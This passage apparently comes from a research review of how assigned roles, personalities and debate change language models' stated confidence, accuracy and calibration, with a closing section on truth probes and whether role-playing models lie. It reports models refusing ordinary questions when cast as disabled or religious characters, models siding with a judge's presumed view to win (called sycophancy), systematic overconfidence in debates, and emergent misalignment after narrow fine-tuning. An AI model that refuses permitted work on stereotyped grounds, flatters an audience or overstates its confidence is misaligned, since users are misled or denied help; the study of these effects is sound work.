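Stated confidence may be this easy to move because it depends so little on how hard the questions are. When Llama rated its confidence in each answer as it gave it, it got 90% of the high-school biology questions right but only 31% of the GPQA chemistry questions. The calibration errors imply that its average confidence was about 90% in biology and 81% in chemistry.

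Xu and colleagues suspected that producing an answer interferes with judging it. Their method, answer-free confidence estimation, therefore uses two separate prompts. One asks only for answers to the ten questions, and the other shows the same questions and asks only how many the model can answer correctly. The table compares this method with two ordinary ones when no role is assigned. Each figure is the ECE averaged over the subjects in the set.

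| Model | Questions | Confidence stated with each answer | Total out of ten, stated with the answers | Total out of ten, asked separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | All | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| | GPQA | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| | Easier biology | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | All | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| | GPQA | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| | Easier biology | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
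| GPT-4o | All | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| | GPQA | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| | Easier biology | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The separate question helped most on hard material. On high-school and college biology, where the models were already well calibrated, it made Llama and Claude considerably worse, apparently by making them too modest. (The paper credits GPT-4o with a 58% reduction in average ECE. Its subject-by-subject figures show that this was Claude's reduction, and that GPT-4o's was 43%.)

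The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, since both use totals out of ten. But a model can estimate its total correctly without identifying which questions it will miss, so "7 out of 10" is little help to someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

GPT-4o also answered 100 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. When it stated confidence with each answer, it averaged 87% confidence and 31% accuracy. When it was asked for its confidence separately, its predicted accuracy was 25% and its actual accuracy was 36%. Xu and colleagues report an ECE of 0.06 for the separate estimates. This can't be correct, because ECE is never smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 0.11 here. The improvement is still very large, since the gap was 0.56 when confidence was stated with each answer.

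The persona experiments used the same method. It lowers confidence even without a role, so it may explain part of why Llama and Claude seemed underconfident in every demographic role. It can't explain the differences between roles, because the method was the same for all of them.

### Personalities and the confidence they state

A role can also contain instructions about how confident to sound. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested personalities on a task that search companies increasingly give to language models, rating from 0 to 3 how well a passage answers a search query. The models also stated their confidence in each rating, from 0 to 100. All of the roughly 15,500 query-passage pairs had human ratings. The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, each with no personality and with high and low versions of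 five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

Instead of ECE, they used two scores. R<sub>O</sub> is 1 minus the average confidence in wrong ratings, and R<sub>U</sub> is the average confidence in correct ones. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{HMR} = \frac{2 R_O R_U}{R_O + R_U}.$$

Low conscientiousness gave the best results. A model playing someone disorganized who leaves tasks until the last minute had a better R<sub>O</sub> and overall score than the default in all 24 combinations of model, prompt version and dataset. High neuroticism also tended to reduce overconfidence, except in DeepSeek-V3. High conscientiousness made GPT-4o and both Llama models more confident when they were right, but did poorly at reducing their confidence when they were wrong. High extraversion is associated with overconfidence in people, but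 only Llama 3 70B clearly showed the same pattern.

Some of this effect comes from the model following its instructions. The neurotic character's instructions included making self-critical remarks and voicing insecurity, so low stated confidence is part of the role. The low-conscientiousness instructions describe procrastination and a relaxed tone but don't mention doubt, so that result is more surprising.

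But the overall score doesn't show that either character was better calibrated. A model that gets 90% of its ratings right and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its HMR is only 0.18. If it always states 50% instead, its HMR rises to 0.5 while its ECE worsens from 0 to 0.4. A model that starts out very confident can therefore improve its HMR by lowering all its stated confidences, whether or not it knows which ratings are wrong. Lower confidence may well have been appropriate, since the models agreed only modestly with the human ratings, but scoring the same experiment with ECE would give more convincing evidence.

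Roles also changed accuracy on this task. Telling the model to be skeptical and point out flaws (the low-agreeableness role) improved agreement with the human ratings for every model on every dataset. For DeepSeek-V3 on one dataset, Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.275 to 0.308. Chen and colleagues suggest that chat models rate too generously and that a skeptical role corrects this. That seems plausible because the human raters judged about 64% of the passages completely irrelevant, which also suggests that the role changed the model's standard for relevance rather than its understanding of the passages.

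In one version of the task, the default instructions already told the model that it was an expert in evaluating relevance, so the personality was added to a professional role.

Stated confidence did carry some information. The researchers trained a classifier on the ratings from all eleven conditions for a fresh set of passages, with and without the confidence numbers. For GPT-4o mini without step-by-step reasoning, including confidence raised kappa from 0.321 to 0.364. They didn't test eleven rewordings of the default prompt, which might have worked as well as the personalities.

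### The first tests of accuracy

Early research on accuracy gave users some reason to assign roles. Zheng, Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?*, tested 162 roles, including family members, friends and many occupations, on 2,457 MMLU questions. In the first version of the paper, naming a role improved the performance of three small models, the largest of which was Flan-T5-XXL with 11 billion parameters, by at least 20% over asking the question alone.

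A later version reversed this conclusion. In tests of nine models, including some from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, most roles made no significant difference to accuracy and some reduced it. Matching the role to the subject, such as a lawyer for law questions, added only about 0.4 percentage points. The early gain may have occurred only in older models that did badly when given a question with no introduction.

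Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy would rise a lot if one could pick the best role for each question. But their automatic methods of choosing a role were barely better than picking at random, and for Qwen they were worse. The apparent gain from picking the best role is probably due to chance. If each of 162 roles had an independent 2% chance of giving the right answer to a question, at least one would give it 96% of the time, even if none of them suited the question.

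Some demographic roles made the model much less accurate. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, gave 19 of them to the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 and tested it on 24 sets of questions, from college chemistry to programming. Playing "a physically-disabled person" or "a Religious person" cut its average accuracy by more than 35% relative to playing "a human". Accuracy as "a human" was no different from accuracy with no role. In college chemistry, the religious role cut accuracy by 69%. Yet the same model's answer to a direct question was that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability.

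One of the role prompts told the model to mirror the character's knowledge and abilities, so not every drop in accuracy is a mistake. The model also scored lower as "an average human" than as "a human", which is reasonable because most people can't do college chemistry. No similar reason could justify the drop for a disabled person.

Many of the errors were refusals to answer, for instance on the grounds that the character was disabled and so couldn't do mathematics. Refusals made up 58% of the disabled character's errors and 49% of the religious character's. They matter less for calibration because a refusal contains no claim to be right. But accuracy also fell on questions the model attempted. On college mathematics questions that both characters had answered, Gupta and colleagues found that a Donald Trump supporter was 39% less accurate, in relative terms, than a Barack Obama supporter.

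The experiment didn't measure the model's stated confidence, so we can't tell whether the role made it overconfident. If the model stated the same confidence when playing either supporter, the role damaged its calibration in the second of the two ways. If it was less confident as the Trump supporter, its calibration could have stayed the same even though its answers got worse. Zheng and colleagues didn't measure confidence either.

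Telling ChatGPT-3.5 not to refuse or not to stereotype made little or no difference, but changing the character to "a physically disabled historian" helped on history questions. This suggests that the model inferred what the character would know from the details in the prompt, and that a relevant profession was a better basis for that inference.

For GPT-4 Turbo, the least affected model, 42% of the characters showed a significant drop on at least one of the 24 question sets, compared with 80% for the June version of ChatGPT-3.5 and 100% for the November version. But if each of the 24 comparisons had an independent 2.5% chance of showing a false drop, about 46% of harmless characters would show at least one, so much of the GPT-4 Turbo figure may be noise.

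### Separating the role from the wording

*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 roles (a different list from Zheng and colleagues') with 30 ways of saying "helpful assistant", to separate the effect of a role from the effect of rewording. It tested seven models on MMLU, on a test of social bias, and on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

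Accuracy varied more between the roles than between the paraphrases, which mostly stayed close to the result with no role. A wider range is expected with 162 roles than with 30 paraphrases, but the largest gaps are far too big for that to explain them. Averaged over the three tests, GPT-3.5 scored 21 percentage points higher as an atheist than as a person with a fascist ideology, though its false answers in the fascist role may be a faithful portrayal. On TruthfulQA alone, the gap between its best and worst roles was 39 points. For GPT-4, the average gap over the three tests was less than 5 points.

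Expert roles helped only on a narrow range of questions. Among all 193 prompts, the psychologist role ranked 1st on psychology questions, 20th on social science in general and 56th on MMLU as a whole, where using no role ranked 1st. Even in the right specialty, the benefit wasn't reliable. The best technology role ranked 5th on computer science, but the three technology roles averaged about 23rd, close to the 22nd place for using no role.

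In the social bias test, roles also changed how readily a model committed to an answer. Half of the questions didn't contain enough information to answer, so the correct choice for those was "unknown". The share of all questions on which GPT-3.5 chose "unknown" differed by up to 46 percentage points between roles, compared with 9 for GPT-4. A model that gives another answer when "unknown" is correct is making an error similar to overstating its confidence, although this share doesn't measure stated confidence.

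Luz de Araujo and colleagues later extended the comparison to nine open-weight models and 27 tasks. An expert role either improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78 to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 70B did especially well when another model wrote a suitable expert role for each question. It didn't get significantly worse on any task, and with moderately specialized experts it improved on 37% of them. With very specialized experts, such as one in Minoan civilization, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of the tasks and improved on 11%.

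Their more worrying result is that irrelevant details can lower accuracy. When they told models that their name was Alexander or Fatima, or that their favourite colour was green, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. They scored each model by its worst result across such details. Luck alone will usually put the worst of a dozen names slightly below the default, but not 30 points below. Elaborate expert biographies with a name, a hometown and a hobby may therefore carry a risk that a plain "expert in chemistry" doesn't.

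### Aggressive players

A role can also change the model's goal. *Do Prompted Strategic Personas Influence Decision Making in Large Language Models?*, a 2026 study, had a model choose one move in each of 199 chess positions. The model played with a neutral prompt and in three roles: an aggressive player, a defensive player and a beginner who cares mainly about capturing pieces. A simple chess program that looked four moves deep rated the moves.

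The aggressive player chose the same move as the neutral prompt only 26% of the time. It attacked the most, and its moves were less accurate than the neutral ones. The defensive player matched the neutral prompt least often, 17% of the time, but played the best chess, with 70.5% of its moves rated good or best. So how much a role changes the moves doesn't show whether it makes them worse. The agreement rates may exaggerate the effect of the roles, because many positions have several reasonable moves and the neutral prompt might not always produce the same move if run again.

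*LUDOBENCH* (2026), a set of tests based on the board game Ludo, includes an aggressive role prompt that tells the model that attacking opponents matters more than protecting its pieces or moving them towards home. Players win Ludo by getting their pieces home, so a model that follows this prompt and plays worse is pursuing the aim it was given rather than misjudging the position.

### Why the results differ

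A role affects multiple-choice accuracy less than it affects stated confidence, because the answer changes only when a wrong option overtakes the right one. Suppose a role triples the odds of a wrong option relative to the right one. If the odds were 19 to 1 in favour of the right option, they fall to about 6 to 1 and the answer stays the same. If they were only 1.5 to 1, the wrong option now leads by 2 to 1 and the answer changes. Stated confidence has no such threshold, so a small effect can lower it from 80% to 75% on every question. This would explain how Xu and colleagues' demographic roles could change confidence and leave accuracy almost unchanged. Some answers may still have changed, with new mistakes and new successes cancelling out in the average.

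The threshold matters less when a task has no settled answer for the model to recall. For example, how strictly to rate a passage is partly a matter of attitude, which a skeptical role changes. A chess position often has several playable moves, so even a mild preference for attack can change which one the model picks.

The content of the role matters too. "Lawyer" and "uneducated person" imply different levels of knowledge, so a model that plays them convincingly should do better as the first and worse as the second. ChatGPT-3.5 treated disability and religion as if they also implied something about knowledge, though they don't. A favourite colour isn't linked to knowledge even by stereotype, so the drops in accuracy it caused probably come from general sensitivity to wording.

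Larger models should be harder to push off a right answer, because on more questions they favor it over the alternatives by a wide margin. The gap between roles was much smaller in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, which fits this, though the two models also differ in training. But irrelevant details still often hurt all nine of the open-weight models, including those with 70 billion parameters or more. Larger models may also be better at using a role that is relevant to the task. High conscientiousness improved the relevance ratings of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 but did little for Llama 3 8B. The question-answering experiments mostly used models from 2022 to 2024, so any claim that the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 has continued in the models of 2026 would be a guess.

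## How arguing a side in debate raises a model's confidence of winning

A debate with one winner can reveal overconfidence without the answer key that the experiments on exam questions needed. Suppose two models debate whether a city should abolish bus fares, and each privately estimates its chance of winning. If the model arguing for free buses estimates 80% and the model arguing against estimates 75%, the estimates add up to 155%. The two sides' real chances must add up to 100%, so at least one model must be overconfident, even if we don't know who won.

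### What two bets can show

The test works best on averages. In any set of n debates without draws, exactly half of the debaters win, so the average bet should be 50%. If a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are the two sides' bets in debate i, the average overconfidence is

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i+b_i)-\frac{1}{2}.$$

In the bus debate this is 0.775 − 0.5, or 27.5 percentage points. It is also the least that the ECE could be.

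The sum doesn't show which side's bet is wrong. If the free-bus model had an 80% chance of winning, its bet was accurate and its opponent should have said 20%. A high bet can also be reasonable, since a strong debater should expect to beat a weak one.

Two high bets in one debate aren't always irrational. Two poker players can both hold strong hands, and each can reasonably expect to win because neither sees the other's cards. But there is a limit to how often this can happen to calibrated players. Let f be the share of debates in which both sides claim at least 75%, and g the share in which only one side does. These debates contain 2f + g high claims per debate held, and at most f + g of them can come true, because each debate has one winner. If high claims come true at least 75% of the time, then

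$$f+g \ge 0.75\,(2f+g), \quad \text{so} \quad g \ge 2f.$$

Since f + g can't exceed 1, f can't exceed one third. If both sides claim at least a 75% chance of winning in more than a third of a long series of debates, the debaters are overconfident, whatever private information they have.

### Sixty debates between ten models

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models hold 60 three-round debates on six policy motions. After every round, each model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

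The researchers also had models debate identical copies of themselves. In one version, they told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. The table gives the average bets, and the last column doubles the final average to show the two sides' combined bets.

| Debate | First bet | Final bet | Both final bets together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against another model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 167% |
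| Against an identical copy | 64.1% | 75.2% | 150% |
| Against an identical copy, told the chance is 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 114% |

In the debates between different models, the average bet was 22.9 points too high at the start and 33.3 points too high at the end. If every debater had bet the final average of 83.3%, the Brier score would have been 0.36, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

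The increase in average confidence is as much a sign of miscalibration as its level. A calibrated debater may learn during a debate that it is winning or losing, so the two sides' bets should move apart. Their average should stay at 50%, because any evidence that one side is winning is also evidence that the other is losing. Here the average rose by about 10 points, so many debaters must have treated an exchange of arguments as evidence that they were winning, whichever side they were on.

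The paper's best-known figure is less secure. According to the abstract, both sides claimed at least a 75% chance of winning in 61.7% of the debates. That percentage is possible, since it equals 37 out of 60, but the paper gives the same percentage for a different measure. The two measures could have the same value, or one of the figures could be an error. The averages are compatible with a wide range of values, so they don't show which explanation is right. If the abstract is right, the share is nearly double the one-third limit for calibrated debaters. Prasad and Nguyen call such pairs of bets a logical impossibility, which is too strong for any single debate, as the poker example shows. The case for overconfidence doesn't depend on this figure.

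When a model debates an identical copy of itself, neither side is more skilled. One side of the motion may still be easier to argue, or the last speaker may have an advantage, but whatever helps one copy hurts the other. The first bets in these debates were about 9 points lower than in debates against other models, and then rose by about as much as they did in those debates.

Telling the models that their chance of winning was 50% removed the overconfidence from their average first bet. They may have repeated the number without reasoning that the contest was symmetric, as the models in the OptimismBench experiment also repeated any rate that the prompt supplied. After two more rounds of argument, their average bet rose to 57.1%, although the true average was still 50%. Over the debate, the odds of winning implied by the average bets grew by a factor of about 1.3 with the stated baseline and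 1.7 without it. Stating the baseline therefore removed most of the overconfidence, but the models still behaved as if arguing had improved their chances.

Each model could read its opponent's speeches as well as its own, so one-sided evidence can't be the whole explanation. The model may have given its opponent's points too little weight, or its own confident speeches may have raised its bet.

The 72.9% comes from bets the models made after the opening round, so we don't know how confident they were before writing anything. The experiment also lacked a more useful comparison, in which a fresh copy of the model that had argued neither side reads the same transcript and estimates each side's chance of winning in separate questions. If it gave both sides a high chance, the cause of the high confidence would be the wording of the question. If its two estimates added up to about 100%, arguing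 a side would be the more likely cause.

### Winning is not the same as being right

The models' bets are about who will win the debate. A bet of 83% could reflect a high estimate that the motion is true, a low estimate of the opponent's ability, or an expectation that the judge will like the model's style. So the bets can't be read as shifts from default in the sense used for the bus forecasts. A debater could raise its bet from 70% to 85% while its estimate that ridership will rise stays at 40%.

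In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied experienced human debaters at international competitions that assign sides at random. Being assigned a side shifted both the debaters' beliefs about relevant facts and their confidence in the position, even before the debate began. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of exchanging arguments and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. To measure confidence in the position separately from debaters' opinions of their own talent, Schwardmann and colleagues asked about the chances of other teams arguing the same side. Prasad and Nguyen have no equivalent measure of factual beliefs or of confidence in the position.

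Overconfidence may also be useful to people in a way that it isn't to a model betting privately. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that participants were more likely to overestimate their own performance when they expected to have to persuade others, and that the extra confidence made them more persuasive. Prasad and Nguyen take their human comparison from *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance*, in which Meer and Van Wesep compared US college debaters' predictions with their results. That paper tests the theory that some overconfidence persists because it improves performance. The theory also holds that experience may make predictions more precise without removing the bias. A model trained on human writing could reproduce human debaters' confidence without having their reasons for it.

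The model may also be betting in character, even when its opponent can't see the bet. Debate prompts usually cast the model as a determined competitor. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, uses a prompt that makes winning the debater's primary objective and forbids it to concede. A character who follows such instructions would probably expect to win.

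*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) supports the idea that a role can change this kind of judgment. It had models judge whether an argument would change the mind of someone who had posted an opinion online. Models were more likely to be persuaded when playing the poster than to predict that a third party would be. As observers, all the models shifted towards predicting that persuasion would fail. Playing the poster made models more accommodating, while debating made them more confident. Perhaps the models behaved as their roles are expected to, since someone who invites replies is expected to be open to them and a competitor is expected to try to win.

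### Debates without assigned sides

No one appears to have directly repeated the betting experiment on 2026 models. Several newer studies measure confidence in a different kind of debate, in which models try to agree on the right answer to a question. The models state how confident they are in their answers, and both can be right, so their confidence levels don't have to add up to 100%.

In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated causal reasoning questions and defended answers they had chosen themselves. Neither stated confidence below 60%. A model that kept its answer when challenged didn't become less confident, and a model that switched to the other's answer usually became considerably more confident. So confidence can hold steady or increase during a debate even when the models aren't assigned sides. Some of the increase may be justified, because agreement between two models is evidence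 that the answer is right. In 577 cases, a model gave a wrong first answer with over 90% confidence and the discussion corrected it.

Other results suggest that confidence is a poor guide to correctness both before and after debate. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared models that read each other's reasoning with models that revised their answers alone. Depending on the model, 78.5% to 95.6% of confidence scores were exactly 100. Mistral's Ministral model averaged 98.1% confidence on hard arithmetic problems but got 14.4% of them right. Confidence was almost unrelated to correctness before the models communicated, so debate can't have caused most of this mismatch.

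Debate did make confidence less informative in that study. On hard general-knowledge questions, Qwen's average confidence was 4.2 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones when it revised alone, but only 1.4 points higher after debate. The difference fell from 2.5 to 0.5 points for Ministral and from 3.1 to 1.5 for Llama.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found a small change in the other direction. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence 53.5% of the time in the first round and 60.6% in the second, where guessing would give 50%. These results don't directly contradict each other, because one study compared debate with working alone and the other compared two rounds of the same debate. In the second round, though, a model's confidence correlated at 0.69 with its first-round confidence and at only 0.10 with being correct.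 A debater that starts at 73% may likewise stay high largely because it started high, although this wouldn't explain why its bets keep rising.

Telling a model to support or criticize an answer also affects its confidence in each word it writes. *The Confident Liar* (2026) tracked the probabilities that models assigned to their own tokens in a debate between a "Constructor", which supported an answer, and an "Auditor", which looked for faults. The Constructor's text was more predictable. This could be because there are more ways to criticize an argument than to continue one, so it isn't evidence that the Constructor was surer of being right.

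### Arguing for and against the model's own position

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters that a model argues for something it would have said anyway, which none of the experiments above shows. The study used o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer. Of these, 250 were moral scenarios, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction, and 50 were contested opinions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity.

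Each model answered every question five times, and Carro and colleagues took its most common answer as its prior position. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145 questions. They call the prior positions beliefs but concede that the method is relatively weak, since it shows only that a model gives the same answer repeatedly.

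Each model then chose which side to defend before a judge who was described as likely to hold the opposite view. A model that put duty above revenge, for instance, would face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. The models often chose the judge's side, but they rarely gave up their own position when the judge was not described. This difference was significant (p < 0.0001) both in debate and in consultancy, where one model answers the judge's questions without an opponent. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

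Carro and colleagues describe this as sycophancy, but the prompt set convincing the judge as the goal, and picking the side the judge already favours is an obvious way to do that. The result shows that the models put winning ahead of consistency when told to win, not that the judge's views changed theirs.

In the debates themselves, the models argued both sides of each question for three rounds, and Claude 3.5 Haiku decided which side was right. The researchers summarized the results with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a difference of E points between two players gives the stronger one a win probability of

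$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-E/400}}.$$

When both debaters wrote each round at the same time, o3 was rated +110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 +12.9, GPT-4o −35.3 and Gemini −88.3. The rating formula gives o3 a 76% chance of beating Gemini, and it won 80% of the time. All four models had higher ratings in debates where they defended their own position than in debates where they opposed it. They also won more often in consultancy when the side they argued matched their position.

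Yet GPT-5-chat rated models' arguments against their own positions as more relevant, clearer and better at using evidence than their arguments for those positions (p < 0.0001 for each). It compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, without knowing which one supported the model's position. It judged the argument against the model's position to be less aggressive in 46.38% of pairs, so it found these arguments slightly more aggressive on average.

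The p-values don't show that the difference in quality was large. Three pairs per question for each of four models give 1,740 comparisons, enough for a preference of about 55 to 45 to produce p < 0.0001.

### Why the better-rated arguments lost

Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's beliefs resembles lying, which takes people more effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories. Readers might mistake the elaboration for quality. Carro and colleagues doubt that this applies to language models, and the same pattern could arise in a simpler way.

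The judge mostly chose the same side of a question, whichever model defended it. On average, it gave the same verdict in 84.5% of the repeated judgments in simultaneous debates, 85.9% in debates where the models took turns, and 77.7% in consultancy. If the judge usually shares the debaters' positions, a model that defends its own position will usually win even if its arguments are no better.

An invented calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the judge picks its preferred side 84.5% of the time whatever the debaters write, and that this is also the model's preferred side on 80% of the questions. The model then wins

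$$0.8 \times 0.845 + 0.2 \times 0.155 = 0.707$$

of its debates, or about 71%, when it defends its own position, and 29% when it opposes it. That is a difference of about 150 Elo points with no contribution from persuasion. The researchers didn't measure the judge's prior positions, so the 80% is a guess. It isn't an extravagant one, because some of the questions have an answer that almost any chat model would give, such as whether a judge should take a large bribe to let a guilty defendant go.

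This would also help to explain the quality ratings. A model defending the acceptance of a bribe has to find reasons and answer objections, which a model defending refusal hardly needs to do. Its argument can therefore contain more evidence and still fail to convince anyone. The judging tasks also differed, since Haiku had to decide which side was right, whereas GPT-5-chat compared the arguments on qualities such as clarity. Some of the apparent paradox may also come from differences between the two models as judges.

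Another complication is that the debaters wrote for a vindictive judge described in their prompts, but the researchers told the actual judge to be objective and gave it no such character. An argument that appeals to a desire for revenge could impress the described judge but put off the actual one. This would mostly hurt the side the described judge favoured, which was the side opposed to the model's own position.

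Human judges might reach different verdicts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that reading a debate helped people correct their mistakes but didn't help weaker models judging the same way. In consultancy, judges became more confident while their accuracy fell. A weak model that keeps its first opinion is a poor measure of persuasion, and Haiku's steady verdicts suggest that it did this. A better version of Carro and colleagues' experiment would measure the judge's position first, then compare questions where the judge agreed with the debater to questions where it didn't. If models still won more often when defending their own position to a judge that disagreed with it, the advantage would have to come from what they wrote.

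## Whether a model in role believes what it says, and whether it is lying

A model that answers 40% by default and 90% as a free-bus campaigner may have changed its estimate of what free buses do, or it may only be saying what a campaigner would say. The answer reads the same in both cases. The difference matters for honesty, because a false statement can be a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. It also matters in practice, because if the role changes only what the model says, the model still has its default view of the facts while it plays the part.

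### How a truth probe works

*Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why a model's behaviour is a weak basis for deciding what it believes. We judge people's beliefs partly by what they do. Someone who keeps investing in the stock market presumably expects it to rise, even if they never say so. A language model only produces text, and anything in the prompt can influence that text, including a request for its real opinion.

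Researchers have therefore looked inside the model, using a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on its activations. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, built theirs in three steps:

1. They gave the model 800 true and 800 false factual statements. For each one, they recorded the activations at a chosen layer on the statement's last token, which gives a long list of numbers, h.
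2. They fitted a logistic regression, which finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate the true statements from the false ones.
3. They used those weights to score new statements.

The score s and the probability that the probe assigns to "true" are

$$s = w \cdot h + b, \qquad P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

A score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −1 gives 27%. These percentages measure how closely the activations resemble those produced by true statements in the probe's training set, not the probability the model itself assigns to the statement. It isn't clear what a probe trained on settled facts should output for "bus journeys will rise by a third", to which the model might assign a probability of 40%. The probe results below are about facts, so applying them to forecasts requires an extra assumption.

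Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for the probe score together with two behaviours, which are whether the model stands by a claim when challenged and whether it reasons from that claim. They don't claim that the model literally holds beliefs.

### Falsehoods that Darwin would have accepted

To test whether a role changes what a model treats as true, researchers need to know what the character believes, which is hard with fictional characters. Sturgeon and colleagues remark in a post about the paper that nobody really knows what Voldemort takes to be true, so they used 15 historical personas instead. Ten were real people, such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

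For each persona, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted and 120 false statements on matching topics that the character would have rejected. For example, Darwin would have accepted that an invisible "luminiferous aether" carries light, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. If the role made the model adopt Darwin's beliefs, only the statements he would have accepted should score higher, whereas if it made the model more credulous in general, both kinds should.

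The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, with a partial replication on Qwen 3 8B. The researchers induced each persona in four ways, from lightest to heaviest:

- a system prompt giving the character's identity, period, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, placed in the prompt without naming the character
- fine-tuning on 300 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 had written in character
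- character training, in which the model learned to prefer answers based on a written description of the character's voice and worldview, and then trained on self-descriptions in role

They compared these with emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow training. After narrow training on bad medical advice, Llama gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions, up from 0%.

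The paper reports two probe measures that are easy to confuse. The protection gap compares how the scores of the two kinds of falsehood change when the model takes on the character:

$$\text{protection gap} = \Delta s_{\text{accepted}} - \Delta s_{\text{rejected}}.$$

The gap can be positive even when the falsehoods that the character accepts move away from "true". In one set of Llama results for the system prompt, the scores of these falsehoods fell by 0.91 and those of the rejected falsehoods fell by 1.88, a gap of +0.97. The scores of simple true statements fell further, by 2.38.

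The calibrated lift does measure movement towards "true". It puts each model's scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, then subtracts the position before training from the position after it:

$$z = \frac{s-\bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}}-\bar{s}_{\text{false}}}, \qquad \text{calibrated lift} = z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}}.$$

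The table gives the results for Llama. A dash means that the paper prints no comparable figure.

| Method | Identifies as the character | Protection gap | Calibrated lift | Defends the false claim | Reasons from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 100% | +0.86 | – | below 14% | – |
| 32 biographical examples | 50% | +0.46 | – | below 14% | – |
| In-character fine-tuning | 98% | +0.93 | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
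| Character training | – | +0.56 | see below | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | – | – | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Sturgeon and colleagues show how often prompted models defend false claims only in a chart. They say the rate rises at each step from the lightest method to the heaviest, so the rate for prompted models is below the 14% for in-character fine-tuning.

The two probe measures rank the methods differently. In-character fine-tuning produced the largest protection gap but moved the accepted falsehoods only 5% of the way from typical false statements to typical true ones. The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of how deeply a model has taken on a character's beliefs.

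For character training on Llama, the paper reports +0.124, which it calls a lift in one place and a gap in another. The appendix supports reading it as a gap. On the calibrated scale, at the layer used for most of the other Llama results, the gap after character training was +0.201 and was positive for all 15 personas. After in-character fine-tuning, it was within 0.04 of zero. Character training therefore probably shifted what the model represents as true, but the +0.124 can't be compared directly with the +0.28 for emergent misalignment.

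The result most relevant to ordinary role prompts comes from Qwen, the smaller model. The system prompt produced a calibrated gap of +0.033, about 3% of the distance between typical false and typical true statements. The gap was positive for nine of the 15 personas, and chance alone would produce at least nine about 30% of the time. Telling Qwen that it was Darwin, for example, evidently changed very little about how it represented the aether.

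### Standing by a claim when challenged

For the behavioural test, the researchers presented a false claim as something the model had just said and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the model defended the claim, retracted it, hedged or gave an incoherent answer. In a second test, the researchers asked the model a question whose answer depended on the claim.

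When Llama, fine-tuned to play Darwin, was challenged about the aether, it withdrew its claim while staying in character, saying that it was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. Sturgeon and colleagues take this as a sign that the model wasn't committed to the falsehood, but their prompt had described Darwin as modest, inclined to hedge and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, so backing down was also in character. Some of the low rate may reflect the characters' temperaments.

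A comparison with true claims is more persuasive. The same fine-tuned models defended 65% of the true claims that the character would have accepted and 14% of the false ones. Darwin would have believed both kinds, so a perfect imitation should defend them about equally. The obvious explanation for the difference is that the model's modern knowledge affects how firmly it stays in character, though the researchers didn't match the two sets of claims by topic.

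Character training removed much of that difference. Llama defended 62% of the accepted falsehoods and 13.5% of the rejected ones. It also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the untrained model. Qwen defended 17% of the accepted falsehoods after in-character fine-tuning and 42% after character training.

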